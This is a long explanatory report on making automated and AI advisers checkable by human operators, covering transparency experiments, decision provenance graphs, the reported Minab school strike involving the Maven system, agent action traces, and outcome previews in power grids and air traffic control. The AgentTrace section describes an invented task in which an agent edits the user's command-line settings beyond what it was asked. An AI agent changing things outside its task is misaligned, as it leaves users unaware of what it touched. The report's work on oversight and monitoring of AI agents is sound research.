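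That list also includes the nuclear experiments, one of which did not support it. So participants' inexperience does not fully explain the mixed results. Professionals may also gain from transparency because they can check what the system shows against their own knowledge. A navigator who sees that the system plans to pass behind another ship can compare this with the rules and with years of practice, while a student can compare a recommendation only with what the experimenter taught them an hour earlier.

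### The dispute over the SAT model

Reviews of the field are mostly positive. An article in van de Merwe's thesis reviews 17 controlled experiments and finds an overall trend towards better situation awareness and performance without added workload, both when people respond to an agent's proposals and when they supervise it. The results varied with the task, the kind of agent and how far designers had built the information into the main display. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites several reviews, including a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) that pooled the results of separate experiments, as evidence that transparency can make people use automation more accurately without slowing them down.

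These reviews assess whether more transparency tends to help. A harder test is whether the SAT model correctly predicts what each level adds. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues judged it premature to call the model either verified or validated. Verification means checking that a design expresses the model, and validation means checking that the model's predictions come true.

Verification failed because the experiments' designs were inconsistent, as mentioned earlier. For what Bhaskara calls "high transparency", one research team added predicted results to the reasons, another added uncertainty, and a third added the age of the information. Because the teams tested different things, their results wouldn't contradict each other if one addition helped and another did harm.

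Skraaning and colleagues found that the best evidence for the model came from task performance and trust, but even this was unreliable. The model predicts that performance improves with each level, but this happened only sometimes. Effects on workload were mostly weak or absent. Although the model's structure is based on situation awareness, few studies had measured it, and those that did found small effects or none. They also wanted experiments to include a baseline condition. Without one, an experiment can show that level 2 improves on level 1, but not whether level 1 is better than nothing.

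Trust ratings illustrate the problem. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, operators trusted the agent's recommendations more when they saw its reasons and uncertainty than when they saw only the plan, but adding reasons alone made no significant difference. Selkowitz and colleagues found that trust rose when the display added predicted results, but when it also showed uncertainty, trust was no longer significantly higher than with the simpler displays. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies, reports that trust increased with transparency up to a point and that adding uncertainty did not raise it further. These results are a poor fit for a model in which trust rises steadily with transparency. But information about uncertainty should lower trust in some recommendations and raise it in others, and an average rating can't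 show that.

The conclusion against the model is sound, but the convoy experiment gives good evidence that showing reasons can help. The later experiment with 131 students doesn't overturn that conclusion, because its fuller display added levels 2 and 3 at once. A direct test would give separate groups each kind of information alone and in combination, including levels 1 and 3 together, which Chen and colleagues recommend for operators in a hurry. In 2017, Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested that pairing.

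### Time, workload and rare errors

Time pressure probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. In the convoy experiment, people had fifteen seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, but the simulation then paused until they decided, so they could read the reason and look for the relevant message without losing time. The students had up to 25 seconds for each mission and nothing else to do. In the missile game, three new missiles appeared every four or five seconds. A display that has to be read carefully will test well in the first two settings but may be useless in the third.

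Most of the experiments found that extra information left reported workload unchanged. Among the students, workload fell, perhaps because the graphs spared them some arithmetic. But these displays were small, and the agents gave one recommendation at a time. Skraaning and colleagues mention a 2009 nuclear simulator experiment in which showing operators more about the automation overloaded them and distracted them from their main tasks. A control room may contain dozens of automatic functions, so even a short explanation from each could add up to more than an operator can read.

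These experiments differ most from real control rooms in how often the adviser was wrong. It erred in 25% of the students' missions, 33% of the convoy's detours and about 38% of the plans in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues. Researchers need enough errors to score, but people who get a bad recommendation every few minutes have a strong reason to keep reading the explanations.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Gegoff et al., 2023) suggests what happens when that reason weakens. In its experiment, the researchers told participants before each block of missions how reliable the adviser would be. When reliability was lower, greater transparency helped participants accept right advice and reject wrong advice. When reliability was higher, participants accepted more of the adviser's errors, and greater transparency did not prevent this. The researchers suspect that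 participants no longer looked closely enough at the explanations to check the advice. Operators of a mature system are in much the same position, except that they may go months without seeing an error.

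## How can an operator trace where a recommendation came from?

An explanation can describe a calculation accurately and still mislead, as happened when the students' adviser left out the rain. To catch such errors, an operator needs to know which data went into the calculation, how old they were and who supplied them. Scientists keep records of this kind, known as data provenance, so that others can reproduce their results. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) argued for applying the same methods to automated decisions.

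Decision provenance, as they define it, covers the chain of inputs that led to a decision, the nature of the decision, its knock-on effects, and the people and organisations involved. The effects matter because many systems now use one another's outputs. For example, a faulty river gauge might distort a flood forecast, which then changes the settings of a dam. The engineer who notices the odd settings may never have heard of the gauge.

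A provenance record shows what went into a recommendation, while an explanation gives the reasons for it. For the cooling pump with an 80% chance of failure, the explanation gave vibration as the main reason. A provenance record would give the vibration sensor's identity, the time of its reading, the version of the neural network and the name of the technician who last serviced the sensor. An operator who sees that the technician fitted a new sensor this morning has grounds to doubt the prediction without understanding the network. However complete the record is, it doesn't show why the network turned that reading into 80%.

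Singh and colleagues see the record and explanation methods as complementary. An investigator can use the record to find the component that went wrong, which may belong to another company, and then use explanation methods to examine it.

### A recommendation as a graph

The usual vocabulary for such records is *PROV-DM* (2013), from W3C, which sets technical standards for the web. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a reading or a rule. An activity, such as a calculation, happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or running program that bears some responsibility for what happened. Because an entity's aspects are fixed, the noon forecast and the evening forecast are two entities, even if the second overwrites the first under the same file name.

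Relations connect entities, activities and agents, and point back in time. "Used" links an activity to an entity it drew on, "was generated by" links an entity to the activity that produced it, and "was attributed to" links an entity to the agent responsible for it.

In the storm example at the start, a dispatcher rejected a switching operation because it was based on a load forecast from noon. Suppose instead that the dispatcher approves it in a hurry, and a colleague looks at the record a few minutes later. Each row of the table is one arrow in the graph.

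| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, 19:05 | was attributed to | Dispatcher |
| Approval, 19:05 | was generated by | Dispatcher's review |
| Dispatcher's review | used | Recommendation, 19:03 |
| Recommendation, 19:03 | was generated by | Calculation |
| Calculation | used | Sensor reading, 19:02 (line at 104%) |
| Calculation | used | Load forecast, 12:00 |
| Calculation | used | Advisory model, version 4.2 |
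| Calculation | used | Rule: no line above 100% |
| Load forecast, 12:00 | was attributed to | Forecasting service |

The colleague starts at the approval and follows the arrows to the calculation and its four inputs. The sensor reading was one minute old, but the forecast was seven hours old and predated the storm. The colleague can then follow the arrows the other way, from the forecast to everything that used it. If the system made two other recommendations from the same forecast that evening, both need to be reviewed, and one may already be in effect.

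An input can appear in the graph as "used" even if it didn't affect the result. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Similarly, a program can load a forecast and then ignore it. PROV therefore has a separate relation, "was derived from", for cases where one entity influenced another. If a log contains only "used", the operator can see only what could have affected a recommendation.

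### When is an input too old?

The obvious way to test whether an input is too old is to subtract its time from the time of the calculation and compare the result with a limit. The limit depends on the input. A sensor reading might be good for two minutes and a load forecast for three hours, while a rule can stay valid for ten years until somebody replaces it. Here the forecast is just over seven hours old (19:03 − 12:00), so it fails.

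However, the test can pass an outdated forecast if it counts age from when the file was created. Suppose the forecasting service had converted the noon forecast to a new format at 18:55 and sent it out again. The file would be eight minutes old and would pass, although the forecast was unchanged. Software can avoid this mistake by following the "was derived from" relations back to the original observations and counting the age from there.

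Even an accurate age can mislead an operator when conditions change suddenly. If the storm began at 18:00, a forecast from 17:30 is useless even though it is within the three-hour limit. Comparing the forecast with current measurements reveals the error. For example, if the measured load is 8% above the forecast load, the forecast is wrong.

Software can also act on the results of such tests automatically. Singh and colleagues suggest that it could discard data past an expiry date, ignore inputs that came through an unreliable source, or block a model from running on data from a different kind of source than its training data. The operator then has less to check. But a system that blocks a calculation during a storm leaves the dispatcher without advice, so a prominent warning will sometimes be better.

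### From a full record to a few lines

A real recommendation may depend on hundreds of readings, and a dispatcher has seconds. Singh and colleagues warn that provenance data quickly become very complex and that different readers need different amounts of them. An operator mostly needs the exceptions. In the storm, the first screen might show only this:

- **Old input:** load forecast issued at 12:00, before the storm (limit: 3 hours)
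- **Missing data:** 2 of 14 meters silent since 18:41
- **Conflict:** measured load 8% above forecast

Each line would link to the evidence behind it, and the rest of the graph would stay hidden until the dispatcher asked for it. The link should lead to the relevant item, as in READIT, a tool that showed intelligence analysts the original text next to its summary.

Designers can choose what goes on the first screen by asking whether a plausible change in an input would change the advice. In the storm example, the preview showed a third line rising to 97% of its rating. If the real load is 8% above the forecast and the line's load rises in proportion, the line will reach about 105% and break the rule, so the forecast belongs on the first screen. A meter that has stopped reporting can go on a later screen if it could move the result by only a tenth of a percentage point.

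The wording also needs care, as it did with the fog report in the convoy experiment. "Issued at 12:00, before the storm" is harder to misread than "Load forecast, 7 hours", which could be mistaken for a forecast of the next seven hours.

An empty list of exceptions is also ambiguous, like the missing "AOA DISAGREE" message on the 737 MAX. It could mean that the software found no problems or that it never checked for them. A line such as "All 17 inputs checked at 19:03" would show the dispatcher that the software had checked and found none.

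Investigators need a fuller view of the same record than operators do. They may have weeks to study it, and they want everything, including which model version was running, what the operator's screen displayed and which warnings the operator opened. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) also lists system configurations and the state of the workflow as worth capturing. Much of this is useless to an operator during an emergency, but it can't be recovered afterwards if nobody saved it. The law also requires logs for some systems.

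There are two ways to capture the record. Developers can specify what each program logs, which keeps the record compact but misses anything they didn't think of. Or the operating system or another shared platform can log every data flow it observes. This misses less, but Singh and colleagues caution that the volume of data can be enormous. Neither method captures what the operator was thinking, so someone has to write that down.

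### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, reports an estimated 120 children killed, while Reuters (2026) quotes an Iranian ambassador's figure of 150 students. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, to plan strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped the US and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

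Press reports agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school was next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Two anonymous sources told Reuters in March that old data appeared to have been used, though it was unclear how. According to a later summary of US reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), US officials said the military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior officials ignored warnings to re-verify old target intelligence.

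Accounts of the Iran school strike disagree about AI's role. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, and the article notes that reviewers with only outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. The officials in 凤凰网's account said some US Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) is stronger than its summary supports, because the summary also lists outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm alongside reliance on Palantir's system. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude model, but public accounts don't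 establish whether Claude helped select the school.

No official findings have established the cause of the strike. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had held off ordering the usual intelligence review, and Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) covered calls in Congress for publication. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would wait until after the November elections. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

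If the press accounts are right, the case shows that provenance can reveal an old input more easily than a missing one. A display that gave the date of the last image behind each target could have shown reviewers that the classification was years old. But a record of the planners' inputs would not have included the 2019 note, because nothing connected the note to their database. To find missing inputs, software has to search other sources for information about the same location, or at least compare the inputs with a list of what a sound decision requires.

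The reported expectations about Maven also point to a design problem, whatever caused this strike. If staff assume that the software checks the data, and its maker assumes that staff do, the data goes unchecked. The screen should therefore show which checks the software has made on each input and which ones people still need to make.

### Citations and tool calls

A language model that answers from retrieved documents can list them as sources. *AInsight* (Abolnejadian, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that listens to a conversation between a doctor and a patient. Every 20 seconds it updates its summary of the problem, retrieves the five most relevant items from a collection of Canadian health data, and shows the doctor short insights with their sources. The researchers tested it by reading sample dialogues aloud, then traced its statements about pain relievers back to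 specific survey questions. No doctors took part, so the test didn't show whether they would check the sources during a consultation.

Source citations can be wrong in several ways. Suppose an assistant tells a dispatcher that a line can carry 110% of its rating for 30 minutes and cites section 4 of the operating manual. Section 4 may not exist, or its limit may be 15 minutes. The 30-minute limit may come from an edition that the company withdrew last year, or the assistant may have overlooked a later section that forbids overloads in hot weather. Software can easily check that the section exists and the edition is current. Checking whether the text supports the claim takes more judgement, so the link should open the exact passage rather than the manual's first page.

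An AI agent's actions leave a second kind of evidence. When the agent searches a database or changes a file, it makes a tool call, which is a request to another program, and that program can log the request and the result. A language model's own account of its reasoning may be incomplete. In *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) recommend presenting an agent's behaviour as a sequence of concrete actions rather than only as a chat-style summary.

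*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C model to cover such agents. It treats each prompt and response as an entity and each call to a language model as an activity. It also records the model's name, provider and settings, and links every tool call to the model calls that informed it. This puts the agent's decisions in the same graph as the ordinary data and calculations around them.

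One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. Sensors measure each layer as the printer lays it down, and a physics model predicts the consequences of several possible settings for the next layer. A program scores these options, and an agent based on GPT-4o picks one. The agent also takes its previous decisions into account, so one mistake can affect every later layer.

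If the agent makes a strange choice at layer 2, an engineer can retrieve the exact prompt and response behind it. The engineer can also trace the choice back through the scores and the physics model to the sensor data, to see whether the fault began there, and forward to the results it affected. In a part with 1,000 layers, however, the forward search would return all 998 later decisions, because each one used the decision before it. Most of those layers may be fine, and the engineer can't identify the damaged ones from the graph alone.

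Souza and colleagues demonstrated these searches on a workflow that imitated the printer's, because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. They didn't measure whether people found errors faster. Their first implementation also recorded only an agent's name and identifier, not the version of its tools, so an engineer could miss a fault introduced by an update.

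*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the system that suggests a change to a telecommunications network from the systems that carry it out. A language model may interpret the operator's request, gather evidence and draft the change. Other software then verifies and authorises the change, and can reverse it. Zhang and colleagues also propose that a control system should have information about how fresh its data are and the limits of the models that use them.

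This separation lets an operator keep one record that links the request, evidence, checks, approval and outcome. Suppose an engineer asks for less congestion on a link, and customers lose service ten minutes after the change. The record might show that the draft was sound when the software checked it, but that another team altered the network before the engineer approved it. Without the times of the check and the approval in one place, the engineer might blame the language model.

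### What users did with a trace

Peng and Li studied agents that work on a person's own computer, mainly OpenClaw. Users can extend OpenClaw with packages made by other people, called "skills". Of the 16 people they interviewed, 12 sensed that a skill might be risky but couldn't explain what it could do. One was unsure whether a skill ran code or only gave the agent instructions. Interviewees also wanted to know afterwards what an agent had touched and changed, because they couldn't use a warning beforehand to work out what to undo.

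The researchers then designed AgentTrace, a mock-up with five views of a finished task. The views show the order of the agent's actions, the files and services it touched, the permissions it had, what triggered each action, and which changes remain. Twelve other people reviewed three invented tasks, both in AgentTrace and in a chat-style summary with a simplified log. In one task, the agent got a Python program running but also edited the user's command-line settings.

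| Measure | Summary and simple log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions found (of 5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Score for the clean-up plan (of 4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |

All three differences were statistically significant. With the plain summary, people usually understood that the task had succeeded but missed what happened in the background. Their cleanup plans were often vague, such as "I would uninstall it". With AgentTrace, they more often named the settings or packages to inspect.

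The gains are large, but they provide little evidence about provenance in particular because participants saw all five views together. Participants most often praised the timeline, the list of lasting changes and the permission history. The view closest to decision provenance shows what triggered each action. Some participants found it less intuitive, especially when they had to distinguish the user's own request from a skill's instructions or the agent's planning. Each person also saw every task twice, and although the researchers varied the order, people could still have remembered details from the first viewing.

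Participants rated their trust as better calibrated with AgentTrace, at 5.2 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.3 without it. These ratings are self-reported, and even with AgentTrace participants missed about one risky action in four. They were also reviewing a finished task and had been told to look for problems, whereas an operator has to decide before the action, usually while doing other work. A study of operators could base some recommendations on outdated input and compare how often operators correctly reject them with and without the provenance display.

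### What a record costs

Notes about the source of a recommendation add clutter, and each one takes the operator's attention away from the power line, aircraft or patient that the recommendation concerns. Warnings about old data can also be false alarms, so limits on the age of inputs need the same tuning as alarm thresholds.

Privacy problems are harder to fix with a better display. The record behind a medical insight may include a transcript of the consultation, and an agent's log may contain passwords or private messages. Singh and colleagues point out that provenance data can itself be sensitive and may bring additional legal duties. The data also describes operators' actions, so a manager could use it to see how long each dispatcher looked at a recommendation before approving it. That might encourage dispatchers to open the evidence for appearance's sake. Restricting access helps, as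 does deleting details once nobody needs them, but investigators may need the details that a company would like to delete.

A company also has a reason to skew its own records in its favour, because they may be used to decide who pays for an accident. Singh and colleagues therefore want safeguards for the integrity of the logs and of the software that searches them. These safeguards can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the entry was accurate in the first place.

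A provenance graph can be complete, with a name and time on every item, and still give false reassurance because it starts from a wrong fact. Suppose an engineer typed a line's rating as 850 amps instead of 580 in 2019. Every later record would correctly trace the rating to that entry, and a green "verified" mark would mean only that the number hadn't changed since. An operator who sees the mark may be less likely to question the rating than one who sees no provenance at all. The display should show when somebody last compared the number with the actual line, separately from the date of the file, and say if nobody ever has.

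## How can a system show the result of an action before it is taken?

A dispatcher may know that every input to a recommendation is current and correct but still not know what the recommended action will do to the grid. An outcome preview lets the dispatcher try the action on a model first. Laboratory tests of such previews have had mixed results, but some control rooms have used them for decades.

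### From predictor displays to planning simulators

Predictor displays, which show where a machine is about to be, first helped crews steer submarines. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, adapted them for robot arms in space. The operator of such an arm sees it on video a second or more late, and so tends to make a small move, wait for the picture to catch up, and move again. Sheridan's *Review of Teleoperator Research* (1984) explains how a computer can draw the arm as a line figure on top of the delayed video. The operator's commands drive both the real arm and a model of it, so the drawing immediately shows where the arm will appear on the video one round trip later. According to the abstract, the display cut completion times by "50-150 percent". Completion time can't fall by 100% or more, so the figure may mean that people worked that much faster. NASA's *Predictive Display For Teleoperation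 With Delay* describes a version with a shaded "phantom" robot in place of the line drawing.

A predictor display shows the result of a command that the operator has already sent. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* also proposed a planning simulator, in which commands go only to a model of the machine. The operator watches the result, tries again if necessary, and sends the commands to the real machine once satisfied. The model could follow the real machine's movements, so that each trial would start from current conditions. An outcome preview similarly shows the result of a single proposed action before it is taken.

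### Six steps and three power lines

A full preview has six steps:

1. Capture the present state of the system.
2. Apply the proposed action to a model in that state.
3. Compute the consequences.
4. Compare them with the limits, and with what will happen if nobody acts.
5. Show how uncertain they are.
6. Just before committing, check that nothing relevant has changed.

In an invented example, three parallel lines carry 300 MW to a city. A crew needs to repair the first line, and an AI system recommends opening it, which means disconnecting it. Engineers often do quick checks with a simplified "DC" power flow, in which the flow on a line equals its susceptance, b, times the difference in voltage angle between its two ends. These three lines start and end at the same substations, so the angle difference is the same for all of them, and they share the total flow in proportion to b:

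flow on one line = total flow × b / (sum of b for all lines in service)

If the values of b are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.5, the lines carry 120, 120 and 60 MW. Opening the first line leaves a ratio of 1 : 0.5, so the second line carries 200 MW and the third 100 MW. The second line's limit is 180 MW, so the preview shows it at 111%.

But 300 MW is a forecast, and the actual transfer may be from 270 to 330 MW. The second line would carry two-thirds of that, or 180 to 220 MW.

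| Option | Second line at the forecast transfer | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 67% | 60% to 73% |
| Open the first line | 111% | 100% to 122% |
| Cut the transfer to 240 MW, then open the first line | 89% | 80% to 98% |

(The last row assumes that the transfer can still vary by 10% either way.)

The range shows that the line has no margin even at the lowest transfer, and that the overload could be twice as large as the single figure of 111% suggests. A dispatcher who sees only the single figure might hope that demand will come in a little low. In other cases, seeing the range would reverse the dispatcher's decision. If the line's limit were 210 MW, the single figure would be 95% and the operation would look safe, but the range would run from 86% to 105%. The line would overload whenever the transfer exceeded 315 MW, which would happen one time in four if every transfer in the range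 were equally likely.

The comparison with doing nothing matters most when the grid already has problems. Without that comparison, an action that leaves a line at 103% of its limit looks like a failure, even if the line would otherwise reach 115%.

### Contingency analysis

Lightning could also open the first line and push the second to 111%, so the grid in the example was at risk before anyone proposed the repair. Operators look for such weaknesses with contingency analysis, in which software takes the grid's current state, removes one line, transformer or generator at a time, and recalculates the flows. A grid meets the "N-1 criterion" if it can lose any one element without setting off a cascade of failures.

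NERC, which writes the reliability standards for North American grids, requires operators to assess these risks every thirty minutes (NERC, *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real-time Assessments*, 2017). The assessment has to reflect load, generation, outages, equipment ratings and any known faults in protection systems (NERC, *Real time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper*, 2021). These inputs make a good checklist for the first step of any preview. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues found that operators in practice run the assessment every five minutes, partly so that they have time to repair the model if the calculation fails (*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, 2024).

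Anderson and colleagues also explain why operators need the software. An experienced operator can run a simple simulation mentally and knows, for instance, that switching in a capacitor will raise the local voltage, but will find it very difficult to estimate by how much when the grid is in an unusual state.

A preview should include a contingency analysis of the state the action would create. In the example, cutting the transfer to 240 MW and opening the first line leaves the second at a comfortable 89%. But if the second line then trips, the third has to carry all 240 MW, four times its present load.

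### A cruise ship and a blackout

On 4 November 2006, dispatchers at the German grid company E.ON Netz skipped a last check before switching off a double-circuit line so that a new cruise ship, the *Norwegian Pearl*, could travel down the River Ems to the sea. According to the *Final Report* by UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, E.ON Netz and two neighbouring companies, RWE and TenneT, had analysed the switching for 01:00 on 5 November and found it secure. The shipyard then asked for the line to be switched off three hours earlier. E.ON Netz checked its own grid again, but told its neighbours only at 19:00 on 4 November, too late to reduce the power scheduled to flow from Germany to the Netherlands.

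At 21:29 an E.ON Netz calculation showed no line over its limit. The staff then assumed, "without numerical computation", that the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion after the switching. RWE ran the N-1 analysis only for its own grid, which it found highly loaded but secure.

Later analysis showed that E.ON Netz's assumption was wrong. After the switching, the flow on a line between E.ON Netz and RWE rose until it set off an alarm. UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006) adds that E.ON Netz had paid no specific attention to the different settings of the protection devices at the line's two ends. E.ON Netz's dispatchers decided to connect two busbars, the heavy conductors that join the lines in a substation, expecting this to reduce the current by 80 amps. They didn't simulate this step either, and the current rose instead. The line tripped, others followed, and the European grid split into three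 parts. More than 15 million households lost power.

### AI assistants for grid operators

Contingency analysis finds problems but doesn't propose remedies. A grid has so many possible switching actions that computers can find good ones people miss. The review *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) cites a study of a large US network in which computed actions worked better than those based on operators' knowledge and offline studies.

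The time available for a preview depends on the "Last Time To Decide". Mussi, Metelli and colleagues define this in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* as the deadline minus the time the action takes. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 15 minutes and the remedy takes 4 minutes to carry out, the operator has 11 minutes to decide.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) presents a prototype that runs in less than three seconds. When it detects a coming overload, it searches for remedies and gives the operator a ranked list. The operator can test each remedy in a power-flow simulation, with an N-1 check, before confirming it.

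The researchers also tested what happens when the forecast is wrong. They had the system plan switching actions for a simulated grid, then replayed the plans with different wind. In one version, all wind farms produced 10% more than forecast, and in another, 10% less. In the other two, output was 25% higher in one half of the grid and 25% lower in the other. More than three-quarters of the actions still left the grid less congested than doing nothing would have. A small share did much worse than doing nothing, with potentially disastrous overloads. An operator deciding on an action needs to know whether it belongs to that small share. Fuxjäger and colleagues suggest building a similar test into the tool, so that operators can see how each action fares if the forecast is wrong.

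Another approach is to have the system warn operators when it may be about to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which AI agents ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks and could raise an alarm when they had low confidence in their actions. Each alarm used one unit of the operator's "attention budget", which held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 a day. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout, so that a person had time to study the problem and the alarm could still be specific.

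The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. One gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the other before four. Marot and colleagues conclude that neither is trustworthy enough yet. The agents also raised many alarms that were not followed by a blackout. The better one averaged about 0.63 of these a day, which would make roughly 70 over the 16 weeks without a blackout. Some may have been justified, since a grid can be in danger and survive, but dispatchers might well learn to ignore them. No dispatchers took part, so the competition could not test this.

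GridOptions, which is already used in a control room, compares its plans over a 24-hour forecast. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, it still lacks a measure of uncertainty and doesn't let operators enter their own remedy and compare it with the recommended ones. Letting operators do this seems easier than adding a measure of uncertainty, and it would make the tool more like Sheridan's planning simulator.

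### Trial planning in air traffic control

US air traffic controllers began using outcome previews in the late 1990s. The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), which the non-profit MITRE developed for the Federal Aviation Administration, predicted conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. If a pilot asked for a shortcut, the controller could enter the new route as a trial plan. The software compared this plan with the predicted paths of other aircraft and marked any conflict in colour. The controller could then adopt the plan or drop it.

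At the first two centres to use the tool, in Indianapolis and Memphis, controllers gave pilots more direct routes, and the agency reported savings for airlines. A later British tool, iFACTS, also lets controllers test an instruction before giving it, and the company that runs the service reported that sectors could handle more traffic. These results are good evidence that controllers found the previews useful in real work, but they measure efficiency and don't show how often a preview prevented a mistake.

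Trial planning has one advantage over most AI assistants: the controller thinks of the action and the software checks it, so a mistake in the idea is unlikely to coincide with a mistake in the check. Its main weakness is that controllers must enter every instruction into the software. If a controller turned an aircraft by radio without entering the turn, URET kept predicting conflicts for the aircraft's old route.

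### Dry runs and change lists

Software engineers use a kind of preview that takes fewer resources, called a dry run, in which a program goes through its steps without changing anything and lists the changes it would make. Terraform, a widely used program for managing cloud computing systems, compares the system that engineers have described with the one that exists, then lists what it would create, change or destroy. AI agents often show people similar lists when asking them to approve a plan.

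Suppose the list contains one change, to a firewall rule that lets a group of computers reach a database. The list is accurate, and the engineer approves it. That night the billing program, which runs on one of those computers, fails because it can't reach the database. The list showed the change but not its consequences. To predict the failure, the software would have needed a record of which programs use the connection, or a copy of the system to test the change on.

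Still, a change list involves very little prediction, so it is seldom wrong about what it covers. It is also a good way to catch an action aimed at the wrong target, such as a command that would delete the live database instead of the test one.

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned AI assistant that would also use a change list. It is intended for the FIT detector at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The detector signals when particles have collided, and the ALICE experiment can't collect physics data without it. At first the assistant could only read data and give advice. Later it could offer "Quick Commands", such as resetting a particular set of circuit boards. It would give its reasons and list the low-level operations involved, and nothing would happen until the operator confirmed. The control software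 would then check the equipment's state and block the command if, for example, the particle beam was in an unexpected condition.

The operator would see the operations but not a simulation of their effects. Omitting the simulation is more defensible at CERN than in the firewall example, because each command would be a procedure that experts had approved in advance for known conditions. The experts would already have worked out the consequences, and the check on the equipment would confirm that their assumptions still held. Mermer and colleagues have no results yet.

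### How previews go wrong

A preview is only as good as its model. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested a program that simulates each command from an AI agent on a small model grid and blocks any that would break a limit. When the simulation matched the grid exactly, the program let through none of 421 unsafe commands. This says little, as Rafy acknowledges, because the same model decided which commands were unsafe in the first place. Rafy then introduced errors:

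| Size of error | Unsafe commands accepted, wrong loads | Unsafe commands accepted, line limits set too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

The errors in load went in both directions and partly cancelled out, while the errors in the limits all made the grid look stronger than it was. Designers can allow for such errors with a safety margin, though this also blocks some safe actions. They can also compare each preview with what happened afterwards. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) notes that control rooms often monitor the consequences of their actions poorly, and recommends a detailed report after each action. Such reports would help operators learn and would show when a model is consistently wrong in one direction.

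Even an accurate model can leave out a side effect. The usual power-flow calculation gives the flows and voltages after the grid has settled. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) points out that it can't establish whether the grid will remain stable after a disturbance. A line loaded to 89% may look safe even though the switching would set off growing swings between generators. Adding a stability simulation helps, but no preview covers everything, so each one should list what was not checked.

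A preview can also miss problems if it stops too soon. An action that relieves a line at 17:00 may overload another when demand peaks at 19:00. In the competition that Marot and colleagues ran, the best agent looked up to four actions ahead, while the runner-up chose one action at a time. In one week, the runner-up made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal layout, and the grid blacked out on the third day. The best agent kept the grid running almost to the end of the same week. The agents differed in other ways too, but the runner-up failed as one would expect of an agent with a short horizon. A preview should run at least until the next peak, or until the operator plans to reverse the action. Forecasts are less accurate further ahead, so the preview should show a wider range of outcomes for later times.

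False precision makes all these errors harder to notice. "111.1%" is more precise than any load forecast can support, and showing a range or a few alternative futures would be more honest. Realistic pictures may cause the same problem. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) tests whether off-the-shelf AI video models can generate the view that a remote driver would see if there were no delay. An operator could mistake a generated road for a real one, which was not a risk with Sheridan's line drawing of the arm, so the screen should mark which parts are predictions.

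The system may also change between the preview and the action, as it did when the shipyard moved its departure. Terraform will not apply a saved plan if its own record of the system has changed since the plan was made, although it does not always detect changes made by hand. A power grid changes every second, so the same rule would block every action. The preview should instead list the conditions it depends on, for example that the transfer is between 270 and 330 MW and all three lines are in service. The software can check these conditions when the operator presses "confirm", and run the preview again if any of them is no longer met.

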